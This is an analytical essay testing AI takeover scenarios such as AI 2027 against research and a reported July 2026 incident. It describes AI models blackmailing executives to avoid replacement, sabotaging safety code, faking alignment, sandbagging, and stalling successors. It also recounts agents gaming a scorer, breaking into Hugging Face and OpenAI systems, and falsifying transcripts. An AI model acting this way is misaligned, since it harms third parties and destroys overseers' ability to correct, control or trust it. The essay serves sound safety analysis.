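In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Anthropic investigated why Claude 4 had used blackmail in a test set in a fictional company. One hypothesis was that its behavioural training had accidentally encouraged blackmail, and another was that the behaviour had carried over from other parts of its training.

The researchers then tried several kinds of training on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. The Jerusalem Post reported that Claude models from Haiku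 4.5 onwards had stopped blackmailing people in Anthropic's tests.

So greater capability doesn't by itself make a model blackmail people who threaten to replace it. But the audits show that a model can learn to pass a test without improving elsewhere, which is a reason for caution. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026), whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside models, wrote more broadly in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A real chance to seize power would be very unlike anything in the training, so the training's effects would be least certain to carry over there.

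Newer simulations still produce other kinds of misconduct. In case studies of simulated workplaces, Anthropic describes agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. These cases show how an agent might deceive its employer. To connect them with a takeover, researchers would have to find the same agent deceiving people for the same purpose across many unrelated tasks.

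### When learning to cheat spreads

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) comes closest to producing unintended aims in the laboratory. The researchers told a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, either in training documents or in its instructions. They then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew allowed those cheats. The model learned to cheat, as expected.

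It also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases by making it worse at detecting cheating. When they asked a simple question about its goals, it reasoned privately about pretending to be aligned in half of its responses. Ordinary safety training then made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent.

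This result supports the link that *AI 2027* depends on between cheating for a score and working against the developers. However, the experiment made cheating easy, since the model knew the cheats in advance and practised on tasks where they worked. The researchers also found that when the training instructions said cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. Apparently, the model had been learning from its cheating what sort of character it was, and cheating with permission didn't imply a bad one. If that explanation is right, wider misalignment depends on how developers present a task as well as on what they reward, and they can easily change the presentation.

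### Blackmail in an invented company

The blackmail test comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), which gave 16 models from several developers access to the email of an invented company. In the best-known version, the model reads that an executive plans to replace it that afternoon and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In other versions, models leaked company secrets, and in one very contrived version, many let the executive die.

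Some models resorted to blackmail even when their replacement would have had the same goal, which looks like a preference for survival. But the researchers had designed the scenario to leave them few other options. Each run also started afresh, so any preference the model had ended with it. Clear instructions not to do such things reduced Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%, a large drop but far from enough for safety.

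In another comparison, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was being tested. Role-play alone doesn't easily explain why the model behaved worse when it seemed to believe the story. The comparison also shows how a model could pass a test by behaving better when it recognises that it is being tested.

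These experiments produced cheating, concealment, sabotage and resistance to replacement, which are all parts of the second step. None showed a model keeping one aim across many tasks and seeking power to serve it. Some researchers think even the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were pursuing goals that people had set.

A reader could reasonably conclude that today's models are mostly well behaved, and some worried researchers agree. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that he thought most current models were "pretty well aligned" but that he was still very worried about future ones.

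In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a reason why good behaviour today can't settle whether an AI would seek control. Developers can't safely test an AI on what he calls "dangerous inputs", situations in which it could succeed in going rogue. They have to predict its behaviour there from situations in which it would fail, and an AI waiting for Bostrom's treacherous turn would behave well in those. Laboratory results should therefore change a reader's estimate more for current models than for an AI like Agent-4, which has had far more training on long tasks and could expect to succeed.

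### Why would Agent-4 trust Agent-5?

An AI that wants to keep its power has reason to fear a smarter successor. In a response to *AI 2027*, Gatlen argues that Agent-4 would hesitate to build Agent-5 for much the same reason that OpenBrain should have hesitated to build Agent-4. In the story, Agent-4 takes about a month to become confident that its successor will serve it. Gatlen puts the chance that it could align Agent-5 well enough in that time at 7.4%, and the chance that it would think it had at 21.3%. These are intuitive estimates, but they imply that when Agent-4 believed it had succeeded, it would be wrong about two thirds of the time or more.

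Gatlen expects an unsatisfied Agent-4 to stall. It could do slightly worse research than it can, or let a fault into Agent-5 and then report it, which would give everyone a legitimate reason to wait. Gatlen puts the chance of a delay of at least three months at 58.2% if Agent-4 is unsatisfied. The chance that it is unsatisfied is 78.7%, so the chance of both is about 46%.

In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, so it doesn't have to trust whatever model OpenBrain trains next. It can choose the architecture, the training and the tests. It also does some stalling, deliberately doing poor work on research that would lead to its replacement by something it doesn't control. Its goal for Agent-5 is much simpler than OpenBrain's long list of rules.

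Being the designer helps only if designers can choose a model's values, and the evidence that they can is mixed. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could then end up with different values, depending on which documents they were trained on. An AI in charge of training could use this kind of influence, but so could people. Lindsey's observation that such training often generalises poorly would also apply to Agent-4's methods, unless it found better ones.

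Agent-4 would also have trouble checking the result. The commentary *Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'* raises this problem for the slowdown ending, where the model Safer-4 reports that its own alignment training succeeded. The commentary asks how Safer-4 could be sure, and whether any two organisms have ever been perfectly aligned. Agent-4 would face the same doubt about a smarter Agent-5.

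If Gatlen is right, the scenario is more likely to be delayed than prevented. DeepCent is only two months behind, so a three-month delay would put Agent-4 at risk of losing to a foreign AI that had no obligation to it. Gatlen accepts that such pressure might eventually force Agent-4 to build Agent-5 anyway. If Agent-4 built it badly, Agent-5 could end up serving neither Agent-4 nor people. The delay would mainly help by giving OpenBrain's staff more time to find the evidence against Agent-4.

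### Would the copies act as one?

Copies of a model share the same network but can still have conflicting interests, just as two equally selfish twins might fight over an inheritance. Copies that all want the world to contain more AI research have a reason to work together. But if each copy wants a high score on its own task, a copy that writes code and a copy that earns points by finding faults in that code are opponents.

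In *AI 2027*, the AI's copies come to share a goal through training. OpenBrain gives Agent-3 research problems to solve together with a thousand other copies, and the more impressive their joint result, the higher the score. Agent-4 trains in whole simulated companies made up of its own copies. Groups that cooperate do better, so each copy comes to work for the group's success. This is plausible for ordinary work, but cooperating on assigned tasks is very different from sharing a secret plan, which the scoring would not directly reward.

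*Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'* doubts that companies would build AI as artificial employees that keep running with their own memories. Its author would rather send a large job to a server and get the result hours later. Jobs that short leave an AI little time to conspire. But the author also wants everything the software learns to be available to all future jobs, and separate copies could use that shared memory to keep a plan going. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain exposes Agent-4 only after cutting such a link between its copies.

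Copies of an AI that want the same thing still have to agree on what to do. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander treats communication between AIs as pivotal, because researchers can't check messages in neuralese for signs of a plot. If the AIs write to each other in English, as in the slowdown ending, companies can monitor the messages, perhaps with models too weak to join a plot. Identical copies might sometimes make the same choice without communicating, but they would need to communicate to carry out a long plan that has to adapt to events.

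Developers can also make use of the similarity between copies of an AI. OpenBrain's safety team gives Agent-3 an experiment, wipes its memory, then gives it the same experiment again, presented as an unrelated puzzle. If the two answers differ, a supervisor reports it to a person. To lie consistently, copies that couldn't communicate would have to guess which lie the others were telling.

### Deals between rival AIs

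Cooperation is even harder between AIs with different aims, such as Agent-5 and DeepCent's AI, which make a deal to build a joint successor. Gatlen doubts that the weaker AI could check whether the stronger one was cheating. The two would also have to combine their values in one system, and Gatlen estimates a 90.1% chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract and transplant its values.

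Gatlen suggests a lottery as an alternative. Suppose that in a fight there is a 40% chance that Agent-5 wins, a 10% chance that DeepCent's AI wins and a 50% chance that both are destroyed. If they instead agreed to a lottery that gave Agent-5 an 80% chance of surviving and its rival 20%, with the loser deleted, each would double its chance of survival. But neither could be sure that the loser would delete itself, and there is no stronger third party to enforce the result.

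These are good reasons to doubt the treaty in *AI 2027*, but the plot could still work with a smaller bargain. Agent-5 mainly needs DeepCent's AI not to tell people what Agent-5 is doing. The two AIs wouldn't have to merge their values to keep quiet, and each would soon notice if the other told people, because people would start asking questions. DeepCent's AI, the weaker of the two, would keep quiet only as long as it expected to do better under Agent-5 than under the people it could warn.

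## Comparing the story with the 2026 Hugging Face incident

In the third step of a takeover scenario, the AI gains a hidden foothold, and copies of it work together without the company noticing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents did something close to this during a routine security test, then used that access to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI calls this the first known unauthorised attack by a group of AI agents.

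Most of the evidence comes from two reports published on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers what the agents did and wrote. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI's own technical report covers a longer period and the company's response.

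### How the agents found one another

The security test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a piece of software with a flaw. The agent must use that flaw to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't give enough access. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. To measure its models' maximum capability, OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses for customers.

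About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

The agents had started communicating two months earlier. On 12 May, during training, an agent that was missing a file left a note on a shared internal service, asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet, partly by using these notes. An internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access at about that time.

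On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the shared service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the service as a message board. The on-call staff said there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July, the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the messages, and resumed its security tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the crash did not realise the message board existed.

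A day later, an agent with an impossible task started a new board by asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages there. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents, all of which OpenAI had meant to work alone, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Within an hour, one agent had suggested a way to work out the flag for any task without doing the task, and another soon confirmed that it worked. Submitting that flag would have earned full marks, but the agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had found the flag. OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, but hundreds of agents spent the next few days trying to fool it.

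Some of the agents hoped that Hugging Face held records of other test runs, which might reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face login details online and shared them. Early the next morning, the same agent extracted private data from one of Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others dropped their projects to join in. About 700 agents took part in the attack. They ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories, but none of this improved their scores.

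The attack slowed early on 12 July, when many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended their runs. OpenAI had not yet noticed the attack, so it's unlikely that anyone stopped them in response. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### Administrator access inside OpenAI

The agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems. On 13 July, they regained administrator access to the shared service. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found material the earlier agents had left there and used it to make themselves administrators again. They then gained administrator control of a research cluster, a group of linked computers that supported OpenAI's test environments.

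A security alert went off at 12:03 UTC that day, and OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets, such as access keys, and took full control of one of the cluster's machines. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data.

The alert came 68 days after the first note between agents, 22 days after the earlier alert that staff had decided not to act on, and eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI first found evidence on 20 July that the attackers might have been its own agents.

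### What the agents were trying to achieve

Wijk and colleagues studied the agents' motives by having an AI classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 wanted solutions or records from private datasets, and only 21 mentioned helping other agents or strengthening the group. When the AI picked one main motive for each agent, about 60% wanted to understand the scorer and roughly 30% wanted solutions or records. The investigators had no time to check these classifications closely.

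OpenAI's technical report describes the agents more simply, as looking for solutions to copy. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* says its author believed this too until the independent report came out. The investigators' account fits the order of events better, since the agents could produce any flag before they attacked. OpenAI's shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agrees that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right answer.

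An AI doesn't need a grand ambition to start working against its overseers. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were trying to pass a test, which is a far more modest aim than running a company. That aim still led them to attack the system that was checking their work, and then whatever computers seemed likely to help.

### Cooperation and sacrifice

One agent with a large budget for its run became a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. The agents developed rules for putting work on hold and vetoing plans, and some began signing messages cryptographically after one accidentally impersonated another. The cooperation was uneven. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead when nobody answered. Others ignored requests to pause.

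Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances in order to learn something for the group. One volunteer tried to trigger a reset and never reported back, so the others warned against repeating the test. Another ended its run early after other agents pressed it to, though it still had most of its budget.

Most of these volunteers had little to lose. An agent that had already seen its flag by the improper route expected to fail whatever it did next, and recruiters looked for agents whose budgets were nearly used up. As Cotra recounts on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the agent that invented one type of experiment backed out when its own turn came, because it thought the risk to its score too high. There is therefore good evidence that agents would help each other when they had little to lose, but much less that they would give up a task they expected to pass.

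Over 90% of the agents active on the message board around the time of the attack took part in it, often after noting that it was outside their task. One that declined called the break-in "clearly unethical". Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. But no agent told a person. A search of all the transcripts of what each agent did and wrote found only three to six agents that considered it. Some of these saw no way to report the problem and didn't look for one.

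A hidden group can keep going more easily if members who refuse to help also stay silent. In this case, hundreds of agents knew about the message board, but OpenAI did not learn about it from any of them.

### Falsified records

The agents looked for ways to falsify their transcripts because they expected the scorer to read them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7%, contained a false entry. In some, an agent had run a different command from the one recorded. The false entries the investigators found were all small, obvious trials, and in no case they found had an agent changed an earlier entry, but better falsifications would have been harder to find.

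OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, but the transcripts it gave the investigators contained false entries. Both can be true if the graders and monitors use different records from those transcripts, but neither report explains whether they do.

The agents were trying to fool the scorer and rarely wrote about hiding from people. But they often wrote about getting past automated security checks, and some wrote innocent-looking descriptions for harmful changes to Hugging Face's code. Falsified transcripts could also mislead a human investigator, whatever the agents meant them to do.

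However, the agents did not alter their written reasoning, so the investigators could read their plans to falsify the rest of the evidence. A company could lose this evidence if training taught its models to leave such plans out of their reasoning, just as Google's misapplied penalty taught a model to stop mentioning its cheating.

### The limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the study period, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all their data came from 7 July or later. Their scope excluded the earlier messages during training, the agents' takeover of OpenAI's research cluster on 19 July, and OpenAI's response. The cluster takeover, which is the part of the incident most like a takeover scenario, is therefore known only from OpenAI's own account.

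At first, OpenAI gave them a selection of transcripts that contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. They asked for more, and their final set was much more complete. To test how complete it was, they picked 100 messages at random and had an AI look for the agent that wrote each one. It traced 93 to the exact action and six more to an agent in the set.

The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and the same model had powered some of the agents in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators sometimes took a while to notice its mistakes. It also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, which may have made the agents look better or more impressive than they were. The investigators could not question the research model that carried out most of the attack.

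METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information, though the investigators say that, apart from what they noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

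These limits hardly weaken the account of the main events, which the message board, the transcripts and OpenAI's own records all support. They weaken the findings about motive more, because those depend on an AI's reading of what other AIs wrote. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is also less certain, because the search could have missed a few well-hidden exceptions.

### The incident and the six steps

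| Step | Did the incident show it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The company hands AI research to its AI | No | The agents were taking a test and had not taken over OpenAI's research |
| 2. The AI has aims its makers did not intend | Partly | Agents cheated and pursued the group's projects, but there is no evidence of an aim that outlasted the test |
| 3. It gains a hidden foothold | Partly | Agents worked together unseen and gained administrator access, but only in runs that OpenAI had started |
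| 4. People do not notice or do not stop it | Partly | Staff saw signs from late May and let testing continue, but OpenAI stopped the runs in July |
| 5. It shapes its successors and runs the company | No | Agents left messages and access for later agents, but there is no evidence that they tried to change a later model's aims |
| 6. States depend on it and lose power to it | No | The agents had no control over a government or an army |

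The third step of the story is the closest match to the incident, because copies worked together towards unwanted aims for days without the company noticing. But a foothold also has to last, and the agents had computers to run on only because OpenAI was testing them. Most of the agents on the message board stopped when their runs ended.

The agents did leave things behind that could outlast a run. OpenAI's responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and the agents on 19 July benefited from what others had done six days earlier. Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Platformer, points out that the public evidence doesn't rule out a lasting rogue deployment after 12 July, or even agents copying themselves out of OpenAI, though he doubts that either happened. OpenAI reports no evidence of this and says it rebuilt the affected cluster.

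The fifth step has a weaker parallel. The main research model was in training while earlier agents were using the first message board, and OpenAI found that the model's training had rewarded some similar behaviour. Earlier agents may therefore have influenced how the model turned out, though only by accident. In a takeover scenario, the AI deliberately steers its successors in a direction it has chosen.

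### Cotra's estimate and her six-month forecast

Cotra wrote that the incident felt more than halfway to a takeover. She was comparing it with the reward hacks known six months earlier, in which a single agent might alter a test so that its work passed. Platformer quotes her as citing the number of agents, their cooperation, their deceptiveness, and how ambitious and long-term their misaligned goals were. She thought another jump of this size could lead agents to try very hard to keep a hidden deployment running inside the company.

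Her estimate depends on how one measures distance. The agents' conduct had changed a great deal in six months, but the incident showed parts of only three of the six steps. Her figure makes sense if the later steps mostly follow once agents have a lasting foothold. If winning over successors or gaining hard power is a separate and harder problem, the incident was much less than halfway.

Her six-month forecast was that leading agents would probably be *capable* of setting up a rogue deployment by about the end of February 2027. She did not say that they would take over the company or a government by then.

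The forecast is easier to check than the estimate because it has a date, but finding no rogue deployment by March would not refute it. The agents might be able to set one up but not try, security might stop them, or they might succeed without anyone noticing. A company could test the ability directly by asking agents to set up a hidden deployment in a sealed copy of its systems.

### Did the agents go rogue?

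Vishal Misra, the computer scientist who blamed lax security, told Ortutay that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and communicated because training had rewarded it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, called the attack negligence and rejected the idea of a super-capable AI going rogue.

In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport also blames the company. He argues that an agent will drift from its original goal if a company lets it run long enough without supervision, and that the damage is the company's fault.

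OpenAI's own findings support much of this. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent broke into where the original was stored, copied it and earned a reward. Such attempts to probe off-limits systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, as did serious cases of unauthorised communication. OpenAI thinks that agents learned to cooperate where they were allowed to and then did the same where they weren't. It also found that the settings and instructions it uses for customers could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym.

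But "they did what they were trained to do" is compatible with a takeover scenario. In Cotra's 2022 story, Alex also becomes dangerous by doing what its training rewarded. Nobody at OpenAI meant to reward break-ins, so if the research model learned to break in because doing so worked, it was misaligned even on Misra's account.

Newport also objects to relying on what the agents wrote. Studies have found that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, and a model trained on science fiction may imitate a scheming AI. These are good reasons to distrust the agents' dramatic phrases about sacrifice and the "collective", but not to doubt the break-in itself, which left evidence on Hugging Face's servers.

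The written reasoning also helps explain what the agents did. They could have submitted the right flag at once and passed, but they spent days on a check that didn't exist. That is puzzling unless something in the model represented the check as real. One of Newport's readers similarly argued that describing agents as having beliefs and goals is useful if it helps predict what they do.

Newport first explained the "swarm" as a few agents dividing up their own work. On 1 September, he corrected this, saying that OpenAI had run many hundreds of independent agents. He added that the model's training for cooperation might have made the messages fairly predictable. One of his readers thought that an AI trained to cooperate had simply cooperated. Another replied that delegating parts of one task is very different from hundreds of agents with separate tasks organising themselves without a manager.

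Part of the disagreement is about the word "rogue". The agents did go rogue if the word means knowingly going beyond what people allowed. One of them wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning that Hugging Face's systems were off limits. There is little evidence that they went rogue in the sense of pursuing a lasting agenda of their own. Guerrero-Saade's charge of negligence is compatible with either meaning, since a company can be careless with an AI that is also misaligned.

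### Evidence that would separate the explanations

OpenAI could repeat the test in a sealed environment, changing one thing at a time. For example, it could tell the agents truthfully that the scorer only checks the flag. If they then submitted the flag and stopped, the attack would look like an extreme form of reward hacking. If they kept the message board running and kept gaining more access, that would suggest an aim beyond the score.

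Researchers could test Misra's explanation by giving the same tasks to similar models that had never trained to work with other agents. If these models also formed large groups, rewards for communicating could not be the main cause. Researchers could test the sacrifices separately by giving agents solvable tasks, plenty of remaining budget and no reason to think they had already failed. Agents that still gave up their runs would be putting the group ahead of their own scores.

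Researchers could also give agents an easy way to alert a person. If many agents used it, the agents in July might have stayed silent largely because they had no obvious place to report. Continued silence would be more worrying, especially from agents that had refused to join the attack.

The most useful records may already exist, and an independent investigation of the events of 13 to 19 July could search them for anything agents did inside OpenAI that helped them keep running but did not help them pass the test. Stronger security would be enough if the problem was a badly run test, but much less reassuring if agents had been preparing to keep running after the test, because later agents might do the same and hide it better.

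## Checking whether people would notice and stop it

In the fourth step of a takeover scenario, the people who could stop the AI fail to do so. OpenAI's staff missed or dismissed signs of trouble for weeks in 2026, but they began shutting the agents down within hours of a serious alarm. Those agents were mostly trying to fool a test. In a takeover scenario, people have to fail for months to stop an AI that is hiding from them, while they give it control of more and more of the company.

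### Three ways to fail

Evidence that the AI is taking control may never reach anyone who could act on it. People who see it may disagree about what it means. Or they may agree that the AI is dangerous but keep using it because a rival would overtake them if they stopped.

| Failure | Where the stories use it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody who could act sees the evidence | Cotra's sequence, Sable's overnight test, and *AI 2027* once Agent-5 is running | Better detection, and investigators who don't rely on the suspect AI |
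| People see the evidence and disagree about it | The committee's vote in *AI 2027* | Clearer evidence, or agreement in advance on how much is enough |
| People accept the danger and carry on because of rivals | Partly in *AI 2027* and in Clymer's story, where uneasy staff carry on with competitors close behind | A larger lead, or a deal with the rivals |

Rivals matter in these stories because a company that acts on doubts about its AI risks falling behind them. None of the stories has leaders who are convinced that their AI is plotting against them and use it anyway.

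The committee in *AI 2027* has to decide what to do about such a doubt. The worried researchers have reasonably clear evidence that OpenBrain's methods couldn't reliably detect or remove scheming. They also have signs that Agent-4 may be scheming, but these come from tools that sometimes raise false alarms. Their opponents add that even a misaligned Agent-4 could surely do little harm in a secure datacentre with Agent-3 watching it.

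Reasonable people could disagree about this, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a committee member thinks a takeover would be twice as bad as losing the lead to China, and that a pause would lose the lead half the time. If a scheming Agent-4 would certainly take over and a pause would certainly prevent that, pausing is better when the chance of scheming is above 25%.

Suppose the member starts with a 10% estimate that the AI is scheming, then hears an alarm that goes off for 90% of scheming AIs. If it also goes off for half of harmless ones, the estimate rises only to about 17%, and the member votes to continue. If it goes off for just 5% of harmless ones, the estimate rises to 67%, and the member votes to pause. Another member, who thinks a takeover would be ten times as bad as losing the lead, would have voted to pause before hearing any alarm, because that member's threshold is 5%.

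The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* suggests that clearer evidence would have led OpenBrain to stop Agent-4. In that ending, the committee votes to reassess, partly under public pressure, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down after its copies contradict one another, even though DeepCent is still close behind. A note in *AI 2027* says that this evidence was enough for OpenBrain's leaders and would have been "far more than enough for most people". So the story depends on leaders who demand a great deal of proof before they give up a lead.

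A decision to stop the AI also has to work, so noticing the danger late could be almost as bad as missing it. One objection to the slowdown ending is that Agent-4 could have used office politics to get the result it wanted. The scenario's side replies that Agent-4 might be superb at AI research but much weaker at politics, and that the committee might have cut the copies' shared memory before Agent-4 heard of the decision. In its later story about competing AIs, the AI Futures Project considers it plausible that an AI like Agent-4 would not "go down without a fight".

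### What everyone wants in October 2027

A scenario passes the incentive test if each party acts in its own interests, given what it believes. *AI 2027* passes more easily for some parties than for others.

The chief executive wants to keep both the company's lead and their own job, and proposes the compromise while pretending to be neutral. The compromise gives the worried side something without giving up anything the company values, which makes the proposal one of the most believable moments in the story.

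The safety staff want to stop using Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent replacement, even if it is less capable. But they have little power. During an earlier security drive, OpenBrain sidelined or fired people sympathetic to AI safety, for fear that they would leak. Somebody leaks the memo anyway, which is the main reason outsiders get involved. When the vote goes against them, the safety staff can only keep looking for better evidence.

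*AI 2027* hardly mentions OpenBrain's board, and does so mainly to say that the staff can follow their AIs about as well as a board can follow a company. A real board can dismiss a chief executive, but that power has limits. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. In the scenario, the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive and backs down after intense protests by employees. Staff could also protest or threaten to leave to force a pause, but their careers, and often their shares, depend on the company's success.

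OpenBrain's American rivals want it to slow down and call for regulation in July 2027, but by then OpenBrain has the President's support. In the slowdown ending, these companies accept a government-led merger into OpenBrain in return for concessions, including a place in the project.

The government wants to beat China, but it also fears OpenBrain's growing power and public anger about jobs. Officials already have plans for an emergency shutdown system. When the memo leaks, the White House takes more control of the project, which lets it address these fears without giving up the race.

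China's behaviour is the hardest part to reconcile with the decision to carry on. From August, its leaders are interested in an arms-control treaty because they are behind and have far less computing power, but American diplomats don't take up their approaches. In November the evidence of misalignment frightens the General Secretary enough that he offers unprecedented concessions, and most Americans want their government to negotiate. A joint pause would remove the main argument against stopping, but the President refuses because he thinks the United States is winning. That makes sense only if he also thinks Agent-5 is safe, and by then Agent-5 controls what evidence the committee sees. Readers could fairly object that the refusal in August is too stubborn to be plausible, since no AI was controlling the evidence then.

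### When the AI runs the company

The fifth step makes all three failures more likely. Agent-3 first advises on how to divide resources, Agent-4 then takes on much of OpenBrain's daily operation, and Agent-5 designs a large part of the system that monitors it. OpenBrain has a good reason for each transfer, usually that the AI does the job better. But with each transfer, the company loses people who could check the AI's work or do it themselves.

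Stopping also becomes more disruptive. By October, OpenBrain's dependence on Agent-4 is both a strong reason to stop using it and the reason stopping would hurt. By the end of 2027, senior officials who lose access to Agent-5 would feel as disabled as someone working without a laptop, and people who refuse to use it lose out to rivals who do. The disruption grows just as the evidence the committee member has to weigh becomes less reliable.

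At real companies, the handover has begun but is far from complete. In its assessment of Anthropic's research speed, METR found that people were still in charge of the most important parts of model training in October 2026. But OpenAI's investigators already relied on one of the company's models to read the agents' records. A company can come to depend on an AI to find out what went wrong, even if it never makes the AI a manager.

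### Playing out the decision

Tabletop exercises test incentives by giving each role to a different person. A writer who needs the President to refuse a treaty can write the refusal, but in an exercise the person playing the President has to choose to refuse, after hearing from players who want something else.

The AI Futures Project's exercise takes four hours and needs 8 to 14 players. It starts at the point in the scenario, April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms the best human programmers and China has stolen it. According to its *About Us*, the group chose this date because it is the last point in the scenario that feels anywhere near a robust prediction. After that date, governments will start to consider extreme moves.

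The group has run the exercise more than 30 times, with players who included AI company researchers, congressional staff and journalists. Most games end with superintelligence. Some governments fail to react and leave power with the leading company. The AI sometimes follows human intentions and sometimes doesn't. Every game has included cyberattacks, some have included an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have escalated to a world war. The AI Futures Project describes this range without counting how often each ending occurs, so readers can't get a rate of takeover from the exercise.

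Two variants of the game show how much the outcome can depend on a single role. In one, the American government was much more worried about AI and more competent than the players expect it to be in reality. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't back it because they were afraid to oppose the United States. In the other, China was the worried and competent one, and the AIs won easily. China had little to offer the United States, which was ahead and didn't care about the danger, and had only about nine months of game time before superintelligence. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively.

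In the second game, people also failed to see the evidence. The American companies' safety tests looked mainly for flagrant misconduct. The AI sought power but had ethical limits that ruled out such misconduct, so it passed. Everyone who mattered had AI advisers, and the AIs used every conflict between humans to advance their own aims. One player doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the game.

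Intelligence Rising is an older exercise that began in 2018 as a free-form role-play and became a more structured game in 2019. Players act for states and for companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop radically transformative AI. Its three lead facilitators drew lessons from 43 games, totalling almost 200 hours, played over nearly four years from September 2020. They found that races destabilised the games, and that players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them hold.

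Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, found that in crisis exercises run for officials, governments had to rely on whatever information the developer chose to share. International cooperation was necessary, but the negotiations were too slow. Both findings fit *AI 2027*, where foreign allies know only about outdated models until the memo leaks.

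### What a role-play can't show

Avin (2024) argues for role-play partly because individual experts have biases and partial views that make them poor at predicting the future, and because their disagreements can leave an audience unable to act. He also says the exercises need to be realistic and draw on data, but there is little data on how a cabinet behaves when an AI may be plotting against it.

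Players in an exercise about dangerous AI expect the AI to be dangerous, so they may become suspicious sooner than a real official who has many other problems to deal with. Players can also be less cautious than a real official, because losing a country in a game has no real consequences.

The designers' choices also limit the possible results. A game that begins with stolen AI and China close behind can't show how often a race gets that far. In one RAND exercise, players act as the American officials who advise the President on national security. They discuss courses of action presented by their staffs, which keeps the meeting orderly but gives the designers a lot of influence over what the players consider.

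Another problem is that a person has to play the superintelligence. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI in the AI Futures Project's game, where each 30-minute round represents a few months. The AI became more capable every round, but Adler still had to devise its plans, and he thought they were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's. The players on the human side may therefore win too easily. They may also lose too easily if the group accepts that a superhuman AI can do whatever its player claims.

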